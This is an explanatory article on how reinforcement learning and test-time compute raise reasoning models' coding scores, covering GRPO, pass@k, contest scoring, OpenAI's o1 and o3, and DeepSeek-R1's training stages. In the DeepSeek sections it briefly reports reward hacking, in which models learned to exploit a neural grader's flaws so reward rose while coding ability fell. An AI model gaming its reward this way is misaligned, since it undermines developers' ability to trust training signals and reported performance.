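# How thinking time and reinforcement learning raise the coding performance of reasoning models

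## Reasoning models, the two kinds of compute, and how code is scored

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024, and DeepSeek published a detailed training recipe a few months later. Raschka's mid-2026 explainer, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts most current language models as reasoning models.

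Programming is convenient for studying reasoning models because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Developers can use computation to raise a model's coding score at two stages. Before release, they can use it for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards the attempts that succeed. This is called RL compute. After training, they and later their users can use computation on each new problem, which is called test-time compute or inference compute.

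### Why written steps help

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. The text so far passes through the layers of the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. When asked for code, a model without a chain of thought starts writing the program at the first token.

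*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and gives examples, such as 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. The 12-billion-parameter Codex wrote its function straight away, and a single attempt had a 17% chance of being right. The code fits on one line, but the two conditions are easy to swap, and the wording leaves unclear whether positions count from zero or from one.

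A chain of thought for the same problem might go as follows. Counting from one, the even positions hold 8 and 1. Only 1 is odd, so the sum is 1, which contradicts the example. Counting from zero, the even positions hold 5 and 7. Both are odd, so the sum is 12, which matches the example. The function should therefore add the odd numbers at even positions, counting from zero, and this translates almost directly into the one line of code.

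The benefit also has a more formal explanation. Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design in which every token passes through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can happen in sequence before the model outputs a token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols in order and updates its state after each one. Intermediate tokens loosen the limit because each one becomes input to the next pass, so the model can store a partial result in the text and use it later.

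How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the gain is slight if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, with T steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a boolean circuit of size T can solve. In the paper's experiments, the gains were large on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the one before, and were largest for networks with few layers.

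Following a program in one's head is a task of this kind, since the value of a variable after line ten depends on the nine lines above. These theorems concern what an idealised transformer could compute with the right weights. They don't show that training finds such weights, and a long chain of thought from a poorly trained model may do no useful work.

### Three ways to spend compute on a problem

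The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model think longer. Many current models have an effort setting for this. Raschka explains that in OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models, the setting is a line of text placed before the user's prompt that sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The line works only because the model learned during training to adjust its reasoning to it. For instance, a developer can penalize the model more for each token during reinforcement learning when the line specifies low effort. Inkling, a 2026 model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a word. In each case, the setting changes the length of the chain of thought but not the model's weights.

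Another option is to sample several programs independently and keep one. For mathematics, the system can take a majority vote over the final answers. Voting is harder for code because two correct programs rarely match line for line. The system has to run the candidates and compare their behaviour, or use another method to choose between them.

The third option is check and repair, in which a system writes a program, runs it on some tests, reads the error, revises the program, and runs it again. Like longer thinking, this is sequential scaling, meaning more compute on one continuing line of work, whereas independent samples are parallel scaling. Unlike longer thinking, each run of the program brings in information that the model did not generate. Chen and colleagues treated mass sampling as a rough substitute for this cycle of attempts and bug fixes. Systems can combine all three options.

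### One step of reinforcement learning on code

Reinforcement learning on code needs problems with tests attached. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 17,000 contest-style algorithm problems and 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real GitHub issues. Contest sites often keep their official tests private, so for several thousand problems from two such sites, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. The team used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that caught known incorrect submissions.

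At the start of a training step, the model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. DeepSeek used 16 per problem. Each rollout contains a chain of thought and a program, and the training system runs the program against the tests. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between markers, so that software could separate it from the answer. It did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning tasks, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

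The next job is to decide which rollouts to encourage. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well the model would do, and compared each result with the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout $i$, before any normalisation, is its reward minus the group mean:

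$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The update then changes the weights to make the tokens in passing rollouts more probable and those in failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. Some training recipes filter out such groups. A problem is useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether this training can reach solutions that the base model would never have produced.

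Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that is about 0.43, so the values become +1.73 and −0.58. If only one of 16 rollouts passed, its advantage would be +3.87, so the division gives rare successes on hard problems much more weight. The division may matter less than these figures suggest. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this normalisation, with one computed over the whole batch, and with none. All three performed similarly.

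Two mechanisms keep the update from changing the model too much. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Some large training runs omit the penalty.

Because GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, the group must be reasonably large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods for this reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, trained on 32 questions per step, with 512 rollouts in total. Over 10,400 steps, that made about 5.3 million rollouts, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Generating all these rollouts counts as RL compute.

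This scheme rewards only the outcome, not the individual reasoning steps, so a passing rollout gets credit for all its tokens, including any false starts. Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, and the model re-examined its work and tried alternatives more often.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over a benchmark. Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

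$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the probability that all 16 attempts fail is 0.8^16, or just under 3%. So pass@16 is about 97%.

That calculation works for a single problem but not for a benchmark average. A model with a 20% chance on every problem reaches 97% with 16 attempts. A model that always solves one fifth of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 20% for both pass@1 and pass@16. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. Sixteen attempts would raise the 17% chance to about 95%, but the 0.5% chance only to about 8%.

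In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that a random handful of k contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 16 generated programs are correct, the pass@4 score is 73%, which is the chance that at least one of 4 programs drawn from the 16 is correct. The shortcut formula, 1 − (1 − 4/16)^4, would give 68%. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" used 200 attempts per problem.

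Pass@k assumes that a correct program will be picked whenever the samples include one. But a user who asks for a function wants only one, and usually has no complete test suite for choosing it from a hundred candidates. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt. With 100 attempts and the hidden tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, it solved 44.5%. That improvement over one attempt was less than a fifth of the improvement with the hidden tests. A verifier is whatever picks a program without the hidden tests, such as a few public tests, tests written by a model, or another model. The value of generating many samples depends heavily on how good the verifier is.

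### How contests and repositories keep score

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, gives each participant a rating based on the Elo system from chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. In the standard formula, set out in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a player rated $R_1$ beats one rated $R_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_1-R_2)/400}}$$

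A lead of 200 points means roughly a 75% chance of finishing ahead, and a lead of 400 roughly 90% (Mike Mirzayanov, *Open Codeforces Rating System*, 2015). Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. At the top of the scale, the contestant known as tourist was rated 3503 before one round in 2015.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students. It has three tasks on each of two days, and each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. Tasks are divided into subtasks. A program's score on a subtask is normally its worst score on any test in that subtask, but the contestant keeps the best result for each subtask across all submissions. Under the 2025 rules, contestants can make up to 50 submissions per task and see their score after each one, which helps any system that can produce many different programs.

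In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three submit programs that judges either accept or reject, with no partial credit. The World Finals rules rank teams by the number of problems they solve in five hours, then by total time. Each rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to that time, unless the rejection was for a compilation error. Wrong guesses can therefore lower a team's rank, but they never cancel a solved problem.

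Repository benchmarks are closer to paid work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a bug report or feature request and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce a change. The change passes if the tests that failed before the human fix now succeed and the tests of existing behaviour still do. The model has no access to these tests. The score is the percentage of problems resolved, and the best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

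Later benchmarks have kept the method and changed the problems. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, for issues that include images, and for longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked by hand, was the standard until February 2026. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that some of its tests rejected correct solutions and that some models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later reported that the pass rate of frontier models on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

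Newer benchmarks try to grade more finely. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gives partial credit on 100 tasks written by working engineers, but makes some requirements mandatory. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Averages like these can hide a good deal of chance variation between attempts. On 80 of the tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its runs.

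### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of these scores usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart is a log-linear trend. If a model scores 40% with one unit of compute and gains ten points with every tenfold increase, it reaches 50% at 10 units, 60% at 100 and 70% at 1,000. Although the line is straight, the first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units of compute and the last takes 900.

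The horizontal gap between two lines is a ratio. If one method reaches 60% a full step to the left of another on this chart, it needs a tenth of the compute. A line of percentages can't stay straight forever because it has to stop at 100%, which is why Khatri and colleagues fit their reinforcement learning runs with an S-shaped curve. A Codeforces rating has no such ceiling, so the same progress can look like a plateau on a percentage chart and a steady climb on a rating chart. The horizontal axis also varies between charts. It can show training compute, tokens per problem or price in dollars, and price depends on the seller as well as on the computation.

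The two kinds of compute are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen a model's chain of thought, so, as Raschka points out, a model trained with it usually spends more test-time compute as well, even at the same effort setting. A comparison of the model before and after training therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the longer thinking. The four views in the following sections start from this problem and disagree about what produces most of the gain in coding performance: the reinforcement learning itself, the longer thinking that comes with it, the sampling, testing and repair of many programs, or the scaling of training and thinking together.

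## The case that reinforcement learning drives the gains

DeepMind's early contest-programming systems, AlphaCode and AlphaCode2, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and used a hand-designed procedure to pick ten to submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that scaling up general reinforcement learning makes such procedures unnecessary, because the model learns its own ways of using test-time compute. The model plans, writes a program, tests it and corrects it within one chain of thought. On this view, thinking at test time still matters, but reinforcement learning determines how much a model gains from it.

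OpenAI compared three of its systems, starting with o1, a general-purpose reasoning model. To make o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming and added a hand-built selection procedure for the 2024 IOI. Its successor o3 had more reinforcement learning and did not use that procedure.

### Codeforces ratings from GPT-4o to o3

To rate its models, OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the training data. It ran every program against the full test suite, worked out where the model would have placed among the human contestants, and found the rating that best fit those placings. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, which favors a model that can attempt all the problems at once. To reduce that advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number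 of failed attempts.

| System | Rating | Gain over previous row | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | Not a reasoning model |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | Reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | Further training |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 134 | Reinforcement learning focused on code |
| o1-ioi with a filter | 2092 | 285 | Rejects programs that fail the public tests |
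| o1-ioi with full selection | 2214 | 122 | Adds the rest of the hand-built procedure |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 510 | New model with more reinforcement learning |

Reinforcement learning on code added 134 points, while test-time selection added 407. Most of the 407 points came from the simplest step, discarding programs that fail the sample tests provided with the problem. If the table stopped at o1-ioi, it would be better evidence for sampling and testing than for reinforcement learning.

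The case for reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on o3. Its rating was 510 points higher than o1-ioi's when o1-ioi used all its selection methods. By the Elo formula, a contestant with that lead finishes ahead about 95% of the time. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active Codeforces participants worldwide, whereas GPT-4o was at the 11th percentile.

The earlier steps are harder to interpret. OpenAI treats the 450-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview as evidence for reinforcement learning, but o1-preview also thinks at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so the gain combines the effects of training and thinking time. o1-preview and o1 are both reasoning models, and OpenAI attributes the gain between them to further training, but it doesn't report whether o1 also used more tokens per problem.

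### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

The IOI counts a contestant's best result on each subtask, so the o1-ioi team treated each subtask as a separate problem. For each one, they removed the information about the other subtasks from the problem statement and sampled 10,000 programs.

To compare the programs without the official tests, the researchers had the model write C++ programs that generated random inputs for the subtask. The model also wrote validators, programs that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's constraints. The system accepted an input if it passed at least 75% of the validators, and used 256 inputs per subtask.

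Nobody knew the correct outputs for these inputs, so the system could use them to check whether two programs behaved differently, but not whether either was right. It ran the candidates on all the inputs and clustered programs whose outputs always matched. If each input has only one right answer, correct programs end up in the same cluster, however different their code looks. Clustering also helps avoid redundant submissions. When one program from a cluster of 900 fails the official tests, the other 899 will probably fail too, so it is better to submit a program from another cluster next.

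To rank the clusters, the system first scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, then subtracted points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The team chose the weights by random search, simulating the whole submission process on problems from earlier Olympiads.

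Finally, the system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the contest's limit. It took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the top program from the top cluster. It stopped submitting for a subtask once it had full marks on it. When a harder subtask included all the cases of an easier one that the system had already solved, it discarded any program whose outputs on those cases differed from the earlier solution's.

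### The 2024 Olympiad

The o1-ioi system competed live in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with ten hours to solve six problems. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156 points, so the system's method of choosing submissions added 57 points.

OpenAI also found that with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The system had therefore generated programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure missed many of them when limited to 50 submissions.

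OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. It worked from the original problem statements, without separate prompts for the subtasks, and generated about 1,000 programs per problem, while o1-ioi had generated 10,000 per subtask. Better selection alone can't explain this result, since o3 also beat the 362.14 that o1-ioi scored with 10,000 submissions per problem. But that margin is only 33 points, compared with 183 over the 213 that o1-ioi scored with 50 submissions. Much of o3's advantage may therefore come from producing good programs more often. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also adds new solutions.

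This test was retrospective and used a later version of o3, with more recent training data, than the Codeforces test. OpenAI states that the contest took place after this version's training cut-off. It also searched the training set for the problems and found none of them.

### A model that tests its own code

OpenAI attributes o3's success largely to behaviors the model learned in training. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, brute-force program for the same problem and compares the outputs of the two. The brute-force program is too slow to submit, but it is simple enough to trust as a check.

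In OpenAI's example, a string problem, o3 wrote test code that generates random strings of the letters a and b, one to four characters long, runs both programs on them, and reports any mismatch. The slow, brute-force program finishes almost at once on inputs this small. A mismatch probably means that the fast program has a bug. The check doesn't test whether the fast program is fast enough for large inputs, but one advantage over o1-ioi's generated tests is that the brute-force program supplies the expected answers.

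Rewarding only passed tests can produce this habit, even though the habit itself earns no reward. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts on a problem include a brute-force check and 3 of those pass, while only 3 of the other 12 pass. The mean reward is 0.375. Under the group-relative scheme from the previous section, before any normalisation, the advantages sum to +1.5 for the four rollouts with a check and −1.5 for the other twelve. The update therefore makes checking more probable. The paper doesn't describe o3's training algorithm, but any method that rewards correct programs should have the same effect.

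The brute-force check is good evidence that a model can learn a useful test-time strategy, but weaker evidence about where the 510 points came from. OpenAI doesn't report how often o3 used the check or how it scored without it. Training made o3 likely to run the check, but the check also needs somewhere to run code, which OpenAI provided, and extra test-time compute on every problem.

### How much selection remained in o3's scores

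OpenAI concludes from the IOI results that "large-scale RL training alone" can reach state-of-the-art performance. This overstates what it tested, because it also selected which of o3's programs to submit. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. This rule is much simpler than clustering and reranking, but it still picks only about one program in twenty, favouring those with the longest thinking. OpenAI gives no score for 50 randomly chosen o3 programs, so there is no figure to compare with the 156 points o1-ioi scored under random selection.

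o3's Codeforces rating also involved selecting from many candidate programs. According to an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3 generated 1,162 programs per problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them. OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of up to ten submissions passed.

The same appendix lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each of the 102 problems, so we can estimate how much the selection contributed. One random program per problem would have solved about 46 problems on average, and ten would have solved about 62. The ten top-ranked programs solved 73. For one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of those six first. The rating of 2724 therefore applies to o3 together with mass sampling and a trained verifier, and OpenAI doesn't publish a rating for o3 with a single attempt.

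This makes it misleading to compare 2724 with o1-ioi's unassisted score of 1807. The 510-point gain over o1-ioi's 2214 remains, because that score also relied on sampling and selection, using a more elaborate procedure.

A larger problem is that o3 may differ from o1 in more than reinforcement learning. OpenAI writes that o3 had significantly more training compute than o1, but gives no figures. It also doesn't say whether the two models share a base model, how their training problems differed, or how many tokens each used per answer. Any of these could account for part of the gain. The paper's chart of performance against both kinds of compute, discussed in the next section, covers mathematics rather than code. For code, the ratings show that later models with more reinforcement learning scored higher, but not how many points a given amount of RL compute adds.

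### DeepSeek-R1 and its training stages

DeepSeek published much more about its training, so its models allow a closer test. *DeepSeek-R1* gives coding scores for the finished model and for the intermediate versions. The table below includes scores on LiveCodeBench contest problems from August 2024 to January 2025 and on Aider-Polyglot, which tests how well a model edits code.

| Model | Most recent training stage | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Aider-Polyglot |
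|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional post-training | 36.2% | 1134 | 49.6% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 1444 | 12.2% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of reasoning traces | 57.5% | 1534 | 6.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | First stage of reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 1687 | 25.6% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 64.6% | 1746 | 44.8% |
| R1 | Second stage of reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 2029 | 53.3% |

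DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, so their comparison avoids one of the main doubts about o3, that a different base model might explain the gains. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, yet it scored 310 rating points more than V3 on Codeforces and nearly 14 percentage points more on LiveCodeBench. R1 couldn't use tools, so it couldn't run its programs while thinking. In R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent during training, which fits OpenAI's claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its own work.

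The effects of the later stages are harder to separate. R1's two reinforcement learning stages added 153 and 283 Codeforces points, while the fine-tuning between them added only 59. But the second reinforcement learning stage added just 1.3 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, and DeepSeek calls the coding gains at that stage marginal. The Codeforces figures come from only ten contests, so the gain from any single step is weak evidence.

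Supervised fine-tuning also passed on results of earlier reinforcement learning. Dev1 beat R1-Zero on both contest benchmarks after fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning traces that R1-Zero had originally generated. DeepSeek kept the traces that were readable and reached correct answers, then used V3 to tidy them up. Dev1's higher scores are therefore weak evidence that imitation works better than trial and error.

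Scores on Aider-Polyglot don't follow the same pattern as the contest results. R1-Zero scored 12.2%, far below V3's 49.6%. Part of the reason may be that R1-Zero was poor at following format instructions, since it also scored far below V3 on a benchmark of that skill. The Aider-Polyglot score rose by 19 points between Dev2 and Dev3, which DeepSeek attributes to the code-engineering and other non-reasoning data in the fine-tuning set. Reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks did not by itself produce a good all-round coding assistant.

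These ratings aren't comparable with OpenAI's. DeepSeek used contests from Codeforces' second division, while OpenAI used the first, which is for stronger contestants. DeepSeek's comparison table lists a version of o1 at 2061, almost 400 points above the 1673 in OpenAI's paper.

The effects of longer thinking and reinforcement learning are hard to separate here too. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's rollouts late in training, the model's responses got much longer and its performance jumped. DeepSeek plots this for competition mathematics, not code, but it suggests that some of the benefit of the training depended on letting the model think for longer.

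DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours to train and that the remaining work on R1 took another 46,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000, a modest sum for these gains, though it excludes the cost of the base model. The training also covered mathematics, science and logic, so there is no separate figure for coding.

The base model contributed a good deal to the gains. DeepSeek concludes that its pretrained model already had substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable verifier and enough RL compute brought it out. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models. The same training on a weaker base model might have achieved much less.

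More reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at code if the reward is poor. DeepSeek used a neural network to reward helpful answers to general questions. In one run, this reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model was learning to exploit flaws in the network's scoring. DeepSeek therefore used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Programming contests suit reinforcement learning because a good test suite is much harder to exploit than such a network.

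### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

If reinforcement learning teaches general strategies, later models should do well in contests without special preparation. OpenAI's 2025 results mostly support this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system kept to the contestants' submission limit at that year's IOI and finished behind only five of the 330 human participants. OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose models rather than training a custom model for the contest.

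A month later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system had the same five hours as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions.

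Far less of this system was hand-built than of o1-ioi, because a general reasoning model now selected the solutions. This is close to what we would expect if reinforcement learning drives the gains. But the system still generated solutions with more than one model, chose among them, and had a sandbox for compiling and testing its code. OpenAI didn't publish a score for one model making one attempt.

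An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the same 12 problems, including one that no university team solved. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) write that reinforcement learning trained the model on some of the hardest coding problems and taught it to learn from feedback. They also credit advances in pretraining, multi-step reasoning and parallel thinking. During the contest, several Gemini agents proposed solutions, ran tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. Google doesn't report how much each method contributed, so the result is better evidence for the combination than for reinforcement learning in particular.

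By 2026, OpenAI's systems were beating the best individual programmers. In 2025, its models had not been good enough to enter the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an elite contest in Japan. A year later, OpenAI won both that division and the one for open-ended optimisation problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

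OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that scales compute at test time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Such fast progress suggests that the models improved, but it doesn't show which part of their training got better. Test-time compute clearly also mattered. The system had usually finished earlier contests in under an hour, but here it failed several times on the two hardest problems and took about three hours to solve the first of them.

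*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's smaller contest model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems before specialised training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together added 161 points, raising the score to 291. Part of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model by imitation. A test-time method that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions then added 177 points, raising the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

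NVIDIA's larger model scored 502 on the same problems, and its specialised training included no reinforcement learning. A system built on that model took part in the 2026 IOI under the contestants' time and submission limits and scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. So NVIDIA beat the top human contestant without using reinforcement learning on contest problems. Reinforcement learning still contributed indirectly if the synthetic reasoning traces used to fine-tune the model came from models trained with it, as DeepSeek's did.

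## The case that longer thinking drives the gains

Models usually write longer chains of thought after reinforcement learning, so any gain in the previous section could come partly from the extra tokens. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published two essays arguing that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from this longer thinking. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* takes one early reasoning model and divides its improvement between training and longer thinking. *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares how quickly performance rises as developers add compute for training and for thinking.

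Ord thinks reinforcement learning matters mainly because it teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well, and someone has to pay for that chain every time the model answers a question.

### Comparing models at equal token counts

To separate the effects, Ord needed a reasoning model and its base model. He used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users can run 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, or on with different budgets, so one model gives several points on a chart of score against output tokens. The scores and token counts came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

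With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the points for 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line. Ord followed this line back to the number of tokens that the base model used, which gives an estimate of what the trained model would score if it wrote no more than the base model does. He called the gap between that estimate and the base model's actual score the RL boost, and credited the rest of the improvement to longer thinking. If $S$ is a model's score with a short or long output, the calculation is

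$$\underbrace{S_{\text{RL}}(\text{long}) - S_{\text{base}}(\text{short})}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{RL}}(\text{short}) - S_{\text{base}}(\text{short})}_{\text{RL boost}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{RL}}(\text{long}) - S_{\text{RL}}(\text{short})}_{\text{longer thinking}}$$

He ran it on three benchmarks: MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (problems modelled on a hard American high-school mathematics exam).

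| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers on MATH level 5 and more than ten times as long on GPQA Diamond.

The Mock AIME figure depends most on the shape of the line, because the base model scores so close to zero there that a straight trend can't continue much further down. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the RL boost was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

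His choice of base model is a guess, but correcting an error there would probably strengthen his argument. If Anthropic also improved 3.7 Sonnet in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning, the RL boost in the table includes those improvements and overstates the contribution of reinforcement learning. A more serious limitation is that all three results come from the same pair of models.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already compared these two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. They measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a conventional model's pretraining compute to get the same score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier models in the family and used it to find the compute that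 matched the reasoning model's score. For 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about 10, and results for individual benchmarks and settings ranged from 1 to 100. These factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of roughly three each from training and thinking.

The different units explain some of the disagreement with Ord, but the treatment of 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking off explains more. Ho and Berg attributed all of its gain over 3.5 Sonnet to training. But even in this mode, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, because a model can also reason in its visible answer. Ho and Berg noted this as a source of uncertainty. Ord's method corrects for it by counting all output tokens, so his estimate is better on this point.

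### Running the comparison on code

The three benchmarks Ord used to attribute the gains all test mathematics or science, so they can't show how much of the gain in programming comes from longer thinking. Few published coding results include the data needed for that calculation, which requires a base model, its trained successor, and the number of tokens each one used.

The closest match for his two models is Aider Polyglot, the code-editing benchmark that DeepSeek also used. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it has 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages, and a model that fails an exercise gets the test results and a second attempt. Willison (2025) lists scores and costs for 3.7 Sonnet in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. The score for 3.5 Sonnet comes from Wizwand's *Code Editing on Aider-Polyglot*, which collects published results.

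| Model | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 45.3% | Not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 60.4% | $17.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 32,000 thinking tokens | 64.9% | $36.83 |

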